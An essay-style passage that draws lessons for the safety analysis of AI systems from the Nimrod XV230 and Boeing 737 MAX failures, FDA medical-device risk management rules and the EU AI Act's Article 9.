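On 2 September 2006, the crew of Nimrod XV230 received a fire warning and a smoke warning just after refuelling from a tanker over Afghanistan. The aircraft exploded six minutes after the first warning, as Haddon-Cave (2013) recounts in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. The fire had started in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguisher.

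Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, ran a two-year inquiry for the British government, which published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames the loss on design flaws from three periods. BAE's predecessors fitted a hot-air duct in about 1969, added equipment to it in about 1979, and installed permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. Together these changes brought fuel and heat into the same bay. Haddon-Cave thought fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on the duct.

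BAE replied that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage had disappeared, so nobody could be certain. But British and American air safety agencies confirmed the main conclusions of an earlier military inquiry, which had also blamed escaped fuel and the hot duct.

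### How the work was divided

British regulations introduced in September 2002 made a safety case compulsory for military aircraft. Defence Standard 00-056 contains the Ministry of Defence's general requirements for managing the safety of defence systems, and the ministry's *SMP10. Safety Requirements and Contracts* (2022) describes how officials should put such requirements into contracts. The contractor must run a safety management system, give the ministry safety data it can audit, and take responsibility for its subcontractors' work. Only the ministry can decide how much risk it will tolerate for a military capability, much as American officials do under their own standard.

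The ministry handed much of the Nimrod's safety case to BAE, which carried out the first two phases. The ministry's project team carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work lasted from 2001 to 2005.

BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". These groups overlapped, and the fire hazard from the hot-air duct, numbered H73, was in both. For many of the open hazards, BAE offered only a vague recommendation that somebody should do further work. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified.

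Nimrods had also flown for 30 years, and the people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway". The safety case became paperwork to support that belief. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) called such documents self-fulfilling prophecies, because their writers argue that an aircraft is safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe. He had the same worry about the diagrams that many safety engineers draw, which put the claim "the system is safe" at the top and the evidence underneath.

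The aircraft's record was less reassuring than its 30 years of service suggested. Fuel had leaked in the 1970s and 1980s, and people had come to regard the leaks as normal. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

### Why the adviser and the ministry did not stop it

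QinetiQ never clarified what its role as independent adviser required. It sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting and later signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports.

The ministry's project team put a relatively junior person in charge of the safety case without adequate supervision. It also failed to read BAE's reports carefully or to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the case. When the team dealt with the remaining hazards in the third phase, it classed H73 as "tolerable".

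In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave described the safety case as "entirely outsourced" to the manufacturer. His report is less one-sided, since ministry staff made the last decision about the fatal hazard. BAE had left them with an unfinished analysis, but they could still have noticed that fuel and a very hot pipe shared a bay with no fire suppression.

Nobody from RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, helped write the safety case, though people there were the most likely to have objected to it. Very few of them knew it existed. The ministry's logistics organisation was also trying to cut its costs by 20 per cent in five years, and Haddon-Cave concluded that this pressure had distracted managers from safety. He believed that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of XV230.

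### A malfunction that Boeing rated "major"

Boeing's mistake was harder to spot, because its engineers had finished their analysis and followed official guidance. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they pushed its nose up. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted and the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air was too steep.

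A faulty reading from either of two angle sensors could trigger MCAS on its own. The pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, examined Boeing's safety analysis in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", meaning that it should rarely happen and might reduce control of the aircraft or increase the crew's workload. The two worse ratings were "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determines how strict the requirements are for design, procedures and training.

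Boeing's rating rested partly on four assumptions about pilots:

1. They would readily recognise an unintended movement and could override it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
2. They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
3. They would act immediately to relieve the pressure on the control column.
4. They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing used these assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and they were consistent with the rules and guidance of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. The company also tested the malfunction with pilots in an engineering simulator. The simulator moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement.

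This omission made the test much easier than a real emergency. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, one sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other. The false reading that activated MCAS also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of an imminent stall, and set off alerts that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. MCAS then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered each movement until the last few, which they did not fully correct.

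Boeing had expected pilots to recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a "runaway" stabiliser and to switch off its motor. MCAS instead moved the stabiliser for some seconds, stopped when the pilots intervened, and started again. The day before, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same sensor fault. They noticed the pattern after several activations, cut power to the motor and landed safely. The pilots of the Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019 also appear to have cut the power, but by then the aircraft was so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact they used the electric controls again, and MCAS moved the stabiliser once more.

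These different responses make it debatable how well each crew performed. They do not justify the analysis, because its rating depended on pilots in general responding promptly and correctly.

### More authority and the same rating

Boeing first designed MCAS for fairly high speeds but extended it to low speeds during development. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so MCAS had to move it further. Boeing raised the limit on a single movement from less than one degree to 2.5 degrees.

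The NTSB notes that after Boeing decided to revise MCAS in March 2016, pilots evaluated the hazards again in a motion simulator, and the company judged that the hazard rating should stay the same. Boeing's failure was that it did not examine whether one bad sensor reading, several simultaneous alarms and a more powerful MCAS could together overwhelm a crew.

The "major" rating also shows why an analyst's recorded assumptions deserve as much attention as the result. A reviewer who saw only that the company had tested the revised function and confirmed its rating would have been reassured. The description of the test was more useful because it showed that the test left out the cause of the malfunction.

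### What the FAA could not see

Under American rules, the manufacturer and its suppliers carry out the safety assessments, and the FAA reviews and accepts them. The FAA delegates part of this review through a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, which lets a company's own employees check compliance on the agency's behalf. This means the government doesn't have to employ a specialist for every part of an airliner, but the employees who check compliance have duties to both the regulator and the company that pays them.

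The House Transportation Committee's final report on the 737 MAX has a chapter on FAA oversight and delegation, including conflicts of interest and how mismanaged communications affected certification. In one failure of communication, two Boeing technical pilots deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training requirements about what MCAS could do, as Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department. The group did not learn in time that MCAS could now operate at low speeds, and the training requirements and manuals did not mention MCAS.

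Even an honest and attentive reviewer would have had trouble finding the problem in the stabiliser safety assessment that the NTSB examined. It left out the alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. Checking the document for internal consistency could not reveal this omission, so someone had to ask for a different simulator test.

But delegation explains only part of the failure. In its guidance, the FAA told manufacturers to assume that a pilot would act immediately to relieve the control forces. If FAA engineers had done all the work themselves and followed that guidance, they might have given MCAS the same rating. When the NTSB issued seven recommendations to the FAA, its chairman said the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would."

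### What carries over to an updated AI model

An analysis written to confirm safety could fail in the same way at an AI company, because the failure of the Nimrod analysis did not depend on the details of fuel or ducts. A developer whose previous model served customers for a year without a serious accident may assume that its successor is safe too, and treat the analysis as a formality. That inference would be even weaker than it was for the Nimrod, because a retrained model can behave differently from its predecessor, while the Nimrod's 30 years of service were at least evidence about the same type of aircraft.

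A failure like the 737 MAX's could also happen with AI systems, where it would be harder to prevent. Boeing's engineers knew which function they had changed and by how much, and could have traced the consequences in the cockpit. A developer that retrains a language model usually lacks that knowledge, as with the depot's blank inspection fields. A rule that says "repeat the parts of the analysis affected by the change" would have worked for MCAS, but for a retrained model nobody may know which parts those are. It would be safer to require the company to rerun a fixed set of tests on every new version and to review every assumption about what users will notice.

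The lesson about relying on people probably transfers best to AI. Airline pilots train for emergencies and memorise procedures, yet several simultaneous alarms still confused them. The supervisor of an AI agent may have had only an afternoon's training and may receive no alarm. An analyst who counts the supervisor as a safeguard should have to test that person on the full failure, including whatever else would go wrong at the same time.

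Other lessons apply less well to AI. Haddon-Cave criticised safety cases for old aircraft that described the aircraft as originally designed and ignored their deterioration. A model's weights don't deteriorate, although the work around the model changes. Developers can also run thousands of tests overnight and, if they have kept the previous version, return to it within hours. Aircraft makers can do neither, so cost is a weaker excuse for an AI company to skip a repeat analysis.

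### Whether companies should judge their own systems

Both disasters support a broader objection to company-run analysis. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and her colleague Sarah Myers West argue that people with an interest in building and deploying AI should not decide how much risk is acceptable. Judging whether a system is safe enough requires comparing its risk with a threshold, which depends on how much risk a society will tolerate in exchange for the benefits.

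Khlaaf and West take their model from nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis, suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk that people accept in everyday life. He also held that in a democracy technologists should only quantify the risk, leaving elected representatives, regulators and other experts to decide what is acceptable. Khlaaf and West argue that no comparable deliberation has taken place for AI. Companies have made that decision instead, and they use a supposed arms race with China to justify accepting more risk.

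They also reject average human performance as the threshold for defence systems, since AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. It would therefore not be enough for a contractor to show that its system makes fewer mistakes than the staff it replaces.

Strictly, this argument concerns who accepts risk, and it would allow a company to analyse hazards as long as someone else decided whether to accept them. The two disasters suggest that analysing hazards and accepting risk are hard to separate. The ministry could not make a sound decision about the Nimrod because BAE had concealed how much of the analysis was missing. Boeing's seemingly technical choice of "major" over a worse rating also determined how much protection passengers would get.

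The ministry staff who classed hazard H73 as tolerable had no aircraft to sell, but they had budgets to meet, a schedule to keep and a habit of trusting the Nimrod. If a government moved the whole analysis from AI companies to the office that wanted to buy the system, there would still be a conflict of interest, though a different one.

### The case for making the builder do it

The usual reply is that only the builder knows the system well enough to analyse it, and only the builder can still change the design. A later reviewer can report that one faulty sensor will trigger MCAS, but Boeing had to write the software update that added further protection. Similarly, only a developer can change a model's training data or find out which version a customer is using.

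The timing of the analysis also supports this reply. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety specialists at the University of York whose concerns Haddon-Cave shared, thought it counterproductive to reconstruct a safety case that engineers should have written while developing the system. Writers who start serious analysis only after the design is finished are also tempted to produce what Kelly calls an "apologetic safety case". Because a redesign would be too expensive, they argue that an awkward feature is acceptable.

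British law already gives suppliers some of this responsibility. The Ministry of Defence explains that the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies an article for use at work to test it and make it as safe as is reasonably practicable. Suppliers must also pass on new information if a serious risk becomes known later. They have to allow for foreseeable operator error or inattention, but not for wholly inappropriate uses. The Act refers to articles and substances, so it may not cover a model offered as an online service, but the same duties would be easy to apply to one.

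Haddon-Cave recommended almost the opposite, that the military take over all the safety cases industry was writing or managing, and that frontline operators and maintainers have a major role in them. His reason was also about knowledge of the aircraft. XV230 had entered service in 1969, and the people who flew and repaired Nimrods knew things about them that a consultant in an office did not.

The two positions are compatible because they concern different stages of a system's life. A new AI model has no experienced maintainers, so its developer has to do most of the early analysis. Once a depot or hospital has used it for some time, the staff there will know about shortcuts and misunderstandings that the developer has never seen.

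Civil aviation divides the work in a similar way. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each make a safety argument for their own area. The authority thinks this works because airlines operate in a stable, well-understood setting, whereas military aircraft do very different jobs. AI systems, like military aircraft, do very different jobs, so somebody has to combine the separate arguments. The contractor that adapts a model to a particular task is the obvious choice.

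The builder should have to do the analysis, but it has a conflict of interest, so someone without a stake in the sale should be able to challenge its severity ratings, and a public official should decide what risk to accept.

### Assessors, access and accountability

The Nimrod had an assessor independent of BAE, QinetiQ, that could have made that challenge, but its staff did not read the reports. Haddon-Cave quotes an earlier rail inquiry in which a former railway inspector complained that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. They seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. A contract for AI should therefore specify what the assessor must do, for example give a written opinion on every hazard that could kill someone and every hazard still open. The assessor also needs enough skill to criticise the analysis, which Kelly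 lists separately from the skill to write one.

Regulator access addresses a different weakness, which is officials' reliance on the company's own account. An official who could search BAE's records could have counted the open hazards in an afternoon, whatever the company said at its presentation. Under the Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log*, the record of hazards now has to last for the system's whole life, and staff should update it after design changes and relevant incidents. Access to records would have helped less with the 737 MAX, because the assessment left out the alarms. The FAA needed the power and expertise to run its own test. An AI regulator would need access to the developer's documents and also to the model, including each updated version, under conditions that the regulator chooses.

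Personal accountability gives people a reason to use whatever access they have. Haddon-Cave criticised three managers at BAE, three people on the ministry's team, two at QinetiQ and two senior officials in military logistics. In his 2013 speech, he complained that the ministry's complexity had diluted responsibility until it was hard to tell who was answerable for what. A named person who has to sign that no catastrophic hazard remains open has good reason to check the hazard list before signing.

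People who fear punishment may hide problems or avoid writing them down. Haddon-Cave recommended a "just culture", in which people answer for their conduct but can report mistakes without automatic blame. For an AI company, that might mean penalising a manager who conceals an unresolved hazard but protecting an engineer who reports one late.

Of these remedies, access to the records would have been the easiest way to expose the Nimrod's unfinished analysis. A competent assessor with a simulator would have had the best chance of finding Boeing's error. Accountability supports both remedies, but it can't provide the technical knowledge that each case required.

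### What Britain and the United States changed

Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, and the British government accepted almost all of them. In December 2009 the defence secretary told Parliament how the ministry would respond (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). The main reform was a new regulator for military flying, the Military Aviation Authority. Its rules require the people accountable for risk to life to show in a safety case how they manage that risk. The authority places the main responsibility on the operator, who understands how the system works in use.

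Safety cases proved harder to reform, and a new regulator did not by itself stop people from producing the kind that had failed on the Nimrod. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would begin by assuming safety, but the Military Aviation Authority still uses the old name. The authority acknowledges in its manual that too many safety cases have collected evidence without making a coherent argument from it, and that equipment teams have often led the work. It commissioned research, whose findings were reported in 2016, and added the recommendations it thought appropriate to the rules.

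Britain's defence ministry has since issued a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936 (2024). It covers the whole lifecycle and requires the different parts of the defence organisation to appoint senior officers responsible for dependable AI. The directive is addressed mainly to the ministry's own organisation, so officials still need to put a particular hazard analysis in the contract to hold a supplier to it.

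The US Congress responded to the 737 MAX crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The Act keeps delegation but restricts it. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. The Act also prohibits managers from interfering with employees doing delegated work for the FAA.

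Another provision addresses almost exactly the MCAS problem. It directs the FAA to write rules requiring manufacturers to assess each significant change to an existing airliner design, taking account of realistic pilot response times, and to update that assessment after later significant changes. Manufacturers must also give the FAA their underlying data and assumptions. With AI, it would again be difficult to decide whether retraining a model counts as a "significant" change.

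The Act also led the FAA to require, in 2024, that companies that both design and build aircraft under its certificates run a safety management system, as airlines already had to. Existing aircraft manufacturers have until May 2027 to comply. Each company must look for hazards, control the risks, check that its controls work and name an executive who is accountable for the system. If it finds a hazard that another company is better placed to address, it must notify that company. An AI developer's duty to warn contractors about model updates could take the same form.

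## Medical AI devices: a duty on manufacturers already in force

A company that sells an AI medical device in the United States already has a duty much like the one proposed for AI contractors. It must look for the ways its product could hurt patients, control the risks and keep its analysis current while hospitals use the product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects manufacturers to enforce this duty, and it reviews many devices before they go on sale.

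### From the regulation to the standards

FDA issued its first manufacturing rules for devices in 1978. In 1990 Congress allowed it to regulate design as well, after finding that faulty design caused a significant proportion of recalls. The resulting 1996 regulation explicitly addressed risk analysis only in its provision on design. FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) replaced most of that regulation with ISO 13485, an international standard for how a company controls its design work, production, suppliers and complaints. The change took effect on 2 February 2026.

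The 2016 edition of ISO 13485 now has the same legal force as the text of FDA's regulation. FDA did not give that force to ISO 14971, the standard for managing device risks, and only acknowledges that such standards may help companies apply ISO 13485. But the two standards are closely related. King & Spalding's *Aligns US Medical Device Quality System Regulation with International Standards*, a law firm's summary, notes that ISO 13485 takes its definition of risk, the combination of the probability and severity of harm, from ISO 14971.

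A manufacturer may therefore choose another method of managing risk, but it must have one. When a commenter objected that ISO 13485 does not require a complete risk management system, FDA disagreed. It expects companies to identify, analyse, evaluate, control and monitor risk throughout a product's life, and to update their records when they discover an unforeseen risk. According to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026), the framework "now specifically requires risk management", although the agency also says its expectations have not changed.

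FDA estimated that the new rule would cost about $8 million a year and save the industry about $540 million. The savings come from sparing companies the work of meeting two similar sets of requirements, because many already followed ISO 13485 to sell abroad. The estimate is therefore of little use for judging what hazard analysis costs.

Relying on an outside standard can make the law slow to keep up with a fast-moving technology. If the International Organization for Standardization revises ISO 13485, the 2016 edition remains the law until FDA amends its rule. Inspection practice can also lag behind the rule. Ropes & Gray's *A QMSR State of Mind* (2026) notes that FDA released its new inspection programme three days before the rule took effect. Companies had two years to prepare for the requirements but little time to learn how inspectors would check them.

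The rule covers makers of finished devices but not companies that supply only components. FDA believes it has the legal power to include component makers, but it only encourages them to use the rule as guidance and notes that a device maker can require compliance by contract. A company that sells a language model to a device maker might argue that it supplies only a component. The device maker, like the depot's contractor, would then have to answer for a model it can't fully inspect.

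### ISO 14971 applied to an X-ray tool

In the December 2024 edition of its guidance on AI updates, FDA describes a hypothetical tool that examines chest X-rays of hospital patients with feeding tubes. If a tube seems misplaced, the tool flags the image so that a radiologist can read it sooner. A tube meant for the stomach may have entered the lung, where liquid food can cause pneumonia or death. Like the depot's agent, the tool changes the order of a queue and leaves the decision to a person.

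ISO 14971 uses "hazard" more broadly than STPA does. It means any potential source of harm, such as a wrong result from the model. A hazardous situation is a circumstance in which somebody is exposed to that hazard, and harm is the injury or damage that may follow. What STPA calls a hazard is closest to a hazardous situation. An analysis of the X-ray tool might include these chains of events:

| Hazard | What happens next | Hazardous situation | Harm |
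|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misses a misplaced tube | A nurse takes the missing flag as a sign that the tube is safe | Patient receives food through a tube in the lung | Pneumonia or death |
| Tool flags a correctly placed tube | The radiologist reads that image before a more urgent one | Another patient's collapsed lung goes unnoticed | Delayed treatment or death |
| Tool stops working without an alert | Staff assume that it has found nothing urgent | Images of misplaced tubes wait in the ordinary queue | Delayed removal of the tube |

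Before estimating any risks, the manufacturer writes a plan and decides how much risk is acceptable. ISO 14971 leaves that level to the company's management, within the limits of the law, whereas under the military standard a government official accepts the risk. FDA's review is a partial check for devices that need authorisation, because the agency judges safety and effectiveness itself.

The analysis starts from the intended use and any misuse the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. A nurse who takes the absence of a flag to mean that nothing is wrong is misusing the tool, but the manufacturer has to consider this misuse because it is so predictable.

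To estimate a risk, analysts often multiply two probabilities:

P(harm) = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the chance that the hazardous situation arises, and P₂ is the chance that it then leads to harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 of every 10,000 X-rays show a misplaced tube, and the tool detects 90 per cent of them and misses the other 20. In one in ten of those missed cases, a nurse sees no flag and starts feeding before the radiologist has read the image, so two patients receive food into the lung. P₁ is therefore 2 in 10,000. If half of such patients suffer serious injury, P₂ is 0.5 and the risk of serious harm is 1 in 10,000.

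Without the tool, all 200 images would wait in the ordinary queue. If nurses started feeding too early in one case in 20, ten patients would get food in a lung and five would suffer serious injury. The tool would prevent four of those five injuries, provided that radiologists read flagged images in time. But nurses would take a missing flag as reassurance, so for the 20 patients the tool misses, the chance of premature feeding would double from one in 20 to one in ten, an increase that an average over all patients would not show.

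The estimate is only as accurate as its inputs, and the tool may not still detect 90 per cent at a different hospital. When analysts can't estimate the probability of harm, ISO 14971 has them list the possible consequences and use that list to decide what to control. The military standard takes a similar approach to software.

If a risk is too high by the company's own criteria, the manufacturer has to reduce it. The order of preference resembles the military standard's but has only three levels. For the X-ray tool, the options might be, from best to worst:

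1. Design: remove the "no problem found" message, so that the screen gives nurses no false reassurance.
2. Protective measure: move any unread X-ray to the front of the queue after 30 minutes, whether or not the tool has flagged it.
3. Information: warn staff that an unflagged image still needs a radiologist's opinion before feeding starts.

The manufacturer must confirm that each control is in place and works, and check whether it creates a new risk. If the company makes the tool sensitive enough to detect 95 per cent of misplaced tubes, the number missed falls from 20 to ten. But if false alarms also rise from 5 to 10 per cent of the 9,800 correctly placed tubes, the radiologist has 980 to read instead of 490, so the patient with a collapsed lung waits longer.

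If a residual risk exceeds the manufacturer's criteria and further controls are not practicable, the manufacturer may weigh that risk against the medical benefit. If the benefit does not outweigh the risk, the manufacturer has to change the device or its intended use. It then judges all the residual risks together, because risks that are tolerable individually may together make the device unacceptable. Before release, it reviews whether it has carried out its plan.

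After the sale, the manufacturer collects information about how the tool performs and reopens the analysis if necessary. It might find that nurses on a busy ward rely on a missing flag in one case in four, instead of one in ten. P₁ would then rise from 2 to 5 in 10,000 without any change to the software.

### Approving updates in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This would delay a company that wanted to retrain its model every few months. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The company describes future changes in the plan, and FDA reviews them along with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for AI devices.

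A plan has three parts. The first describes each change the company intends to make. The second sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update, and specifies the results the new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks.

In their presentation *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, FDA officials Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale (2025) stress that such plans are optional. They advise manufacturers to include only a limited number of specific changes that they can test. They warn that a manufacturer's ordinary risk assessment is not enough for the third part of the plan. The manufacturer must compare the unmodified device with versions that each contain one change, and explain how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is.

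The X-ray tool's plan allows the company to retrain the model to detect more misplaced tubes and to make the tool compatible with more X-ray machines. Suppose the plan requires the new version to detect at least 95 per cent of misplaced tubes, up from 90, with the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval above 90. The company tests the new version on 400 images of misplaced tubes that it kept out of training, and it detects 384, or 96 per cent, with a confidence interval of roughly 94 to 98 per cent. Results on the new machines match those on the old ones. If the company has followed the rest of the plan, it can update the labelling, record the change and release the new version without a new submission.

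FDA then supposes that the manufacturer uses the same set of images to train the model to recognise a collapsed lung. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but the company still needs a new submission because the plan did not include that function. ISO 14971 helps explain why equal accuracy isn't enough. Some collapsed lungs can kill within minutes, so a miss may cause more harm than a missed feeding tube. Nobody had analysed how the new flags would draw the radiologist's attention away from the old ones.

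A manufacturer can also need a new submission for a change that its plan includes, if it doesn't test the change as planned. In another of the agency's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but tests it against a different reference standard from the one in the plan. A manufacturer that departs from its plan and sells the device anyway generally breaks federal law, and FDA may ask a court to stop the sales or seize the product.

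For a hypothetical patient monitor in the guidance, FDA allows the retrained model to be slightly less sensitive, within a set margin, in exchange for fewer false alarms. But the manufacturer must compare each version with the original device, a requirement that would be useful in almost any rule about AI updates. If the manufacturer compared each update only with the previous version, ten updates could each lose an acceptable one percentage point of sensitivity, for a total loss of ten points.

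Tests written in advance check only for problems that somebody expected. Even if the depot's contractor had promised to test every new model on 1,000 maintenance notes, it could still have missed the blank inspection field if none of the notes had one. To address this limit, FDA's guidance suggests that manufacturers explain how they will notice previously unknown risks after an update, how they will detect worse performance in particular groups of patients, and whether they can return to the previous version.

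### A separate duty for cybersecurity

The law that introduced these plans also added a cybersecurity duty, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could make them vulnerable to attack. The manufacturer's application to FDA must include a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the sale and a list of the device's software components, including commercial and open-source ones. The manufacturer must also have processes for keeping the device secure and supplying patches.

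The Act doesn't mention threat modelling, but FDA recommends it in its cybersecurity guidance. For the X-ray tool, analysts would map an image's path from the X-ray machine to the hospital's archive, then to the tool and the radiologist's screen. At each point they would ask who could read, change or block the data. Like car makers, they would judge each weakness by how easily an attacker could exploit it.

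FDA recommends keeping this security analysis separate from the safety analysis under ISO 14971 but connecting the two. They overlap when an attack could hurt a patient. An intruder who removes the flags creates the same hazardous situation as a model that misses misplaced tubes, so the 30-minute limit would help in both cases. If the intruder only copies patient records, the breach is a serious security problem but may not change the safety analysis.

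The connection has to work in both directions. If a security engineer makes the tool lock after three failed logins, an emergency doctor who mistypes a password three times can't see an urgent flag. A patch that the security team considers routine can also cause trouble. If a new version of an image-processing library slightly alters the images that reach the model, the safety team might need to repeat its accuracy tests.

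### Recalls, clinical evidence and missing reports

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) compared 950 AI medical devices that FDA had authorised by November 2024 with the agency's recall records. It found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, or about 6 per cent. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement. A recall can mean anything from a software correction to the removal of a product, so these figures do not measure injuries. But when a fault appears within months, it is fair to ask why the manufacturer or FDA did not find it earlier.

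Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation, a test of how well a device works on patients or patient data. Many manufacturers can get a device cleared without a clinical trial by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated* (2024) found no published clinical validation data for 226 of 521 authorised AI devices, or 43 per cent. Since such devices are common, some would appear among the recalls even if validation made no difference. The recall study shows an association and cannot establish that more validation would have prevented the recalls.

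Reports of harm are an even weaker source. *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (2025) examined reports sent to FDA on about 950 AI devices approved between 2010 and 2023, and concluded that the reporting system was not adequate for judging their safety. Hospitals and manufacturers are used to reporting devices that break or injure someone, but an X-ray tool that misses a tube has not visibly broken, and doctors may attribute the patient's pneumonia to the original illness. In its guidance on updates, FDA asks manufacturers how they will track misdiagnoses that do not meet the criteria for an adverse event. A manufacturer that waited for formal reports could miss the errors that matter most for its analysis.

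None of these studies compared companies subject to the duty with similar companies exempt from it, so they can't show how much harm the duty prevents. They suggest that a legal requirement to analyse hazards needs a separate requirement to collect evidence from users, because a manufacturer could otherwise keep its file in order and learn very little from it.

### What carries over to general-purpose AI

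The American device rules show that a government can compel companies to analyse hazards throughout a product's life without prescribing every step, and European law applies a similar idea to high-risk AI beyond medicine. The American rules work partly because a device has a stated intended use. Analysts can use it to decide which patients and mistakes to consider, and FDA can use it to recognise that detecting a collapsed lung is a new function. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, but a contractor's product usually does. If the depot's agent began to order spare parts as well as rank repairs, comparing its new task with its stated use would show that the contractor had to extend its analysis.

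FDA's review before sale is harder for a government purchasing office to copy. FDA has specialists and legal powers that the office may lack, and it isn't buying the device for itself. Its shortcut for products equivalent to older ones would also be risky for language models, as the depot's blank inspection field shows.

The predetermined plan would suit small changes to a contractor's system, such as new defect codes or another format for inspection notes. Replacing the whole language model would change too many behaviours at once for anyone to describe and test them individually. The contractor could keep using the old model until it had completed a new analysis, but only if the developer still offered it. Developers would therefore have to keep the old model available until then, as well as warn contractors about updates. Because FDA left component makers out of its rule, a device manufacturer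 has to negotiate such terms itself.

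## The European Union's AI Act: risk management as a legal duty

Medical device makers already have a legal duty to manage risk, and the European Union's AI Act extends this kind of duty to many other uses of AI. Article 9 requires a risk management system for every high-risk AI system. The duty falls on the provider, which is the company that develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. Providers do not have to comply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest. Separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models already apply.

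None of these duties would apply to the depot, even if it were in Europe. Article 2, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies them. A European defence contractor could therefore build the repair-planning agent without complying with Article 9. If it sold the same agent to an airline, the exclusion would no longer apply, but civil aviation has its own safety rules, which only have to take the Act's requirements into account.

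For a civilian example, suppose a company sells ambulance services a program that listens to emergency calls and ranks them by urgency, and a dispatcher decides where to send the ambulances. The Act lists systems that set priorities for emergency services as high-risk, along with many used in hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), an amending law of July 2026, narrowed this category. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Calling a product efficiency software isn't enough to exempt it, but the supplier is the first to judge whether its failure would be dangerous.

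### The steps in Article 9

European Commission's *Article 9* describes a continuous process that runs through the system's whole lifecycle. It has four steps:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. The ambulance program might rank a heart attack too low because the caller speaks quietly. It might also make callers with foreign accents wait longer, which is a risk to their rights even if nobody dies.
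2. Estimate and evaluate the risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Dispatchers might stop listening to calls that the program ranks low.
3. Evaluate other risks that appear in data from use after the sale.
4. Adopt measures against the risks from the first step.

The fourth step refers back only to the first, which covers intended use. Read literally, this would let a provider evaluate the dispatchers' misuse and then do nothing about it. That reading is hard to defend, because the article's list of measures covers all the risks the provider has identified and evaluated. *Recital 65* of the Act's preamble, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, also calls for mitigation of foreseeable misuse. Under the recital, the provider should explain its choice of measures and, when relevant, involve experts and outside stakeholders.

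A limit with more effect is that Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information. The American military standard requires an official to accept a risk that nobody knows how to reduce, but a provider under the AI Act might argue that such a risk falls outside the article. The provider could seldom make this argument honestly, because it can nearly always warn the user, and a warning counts as technical information.

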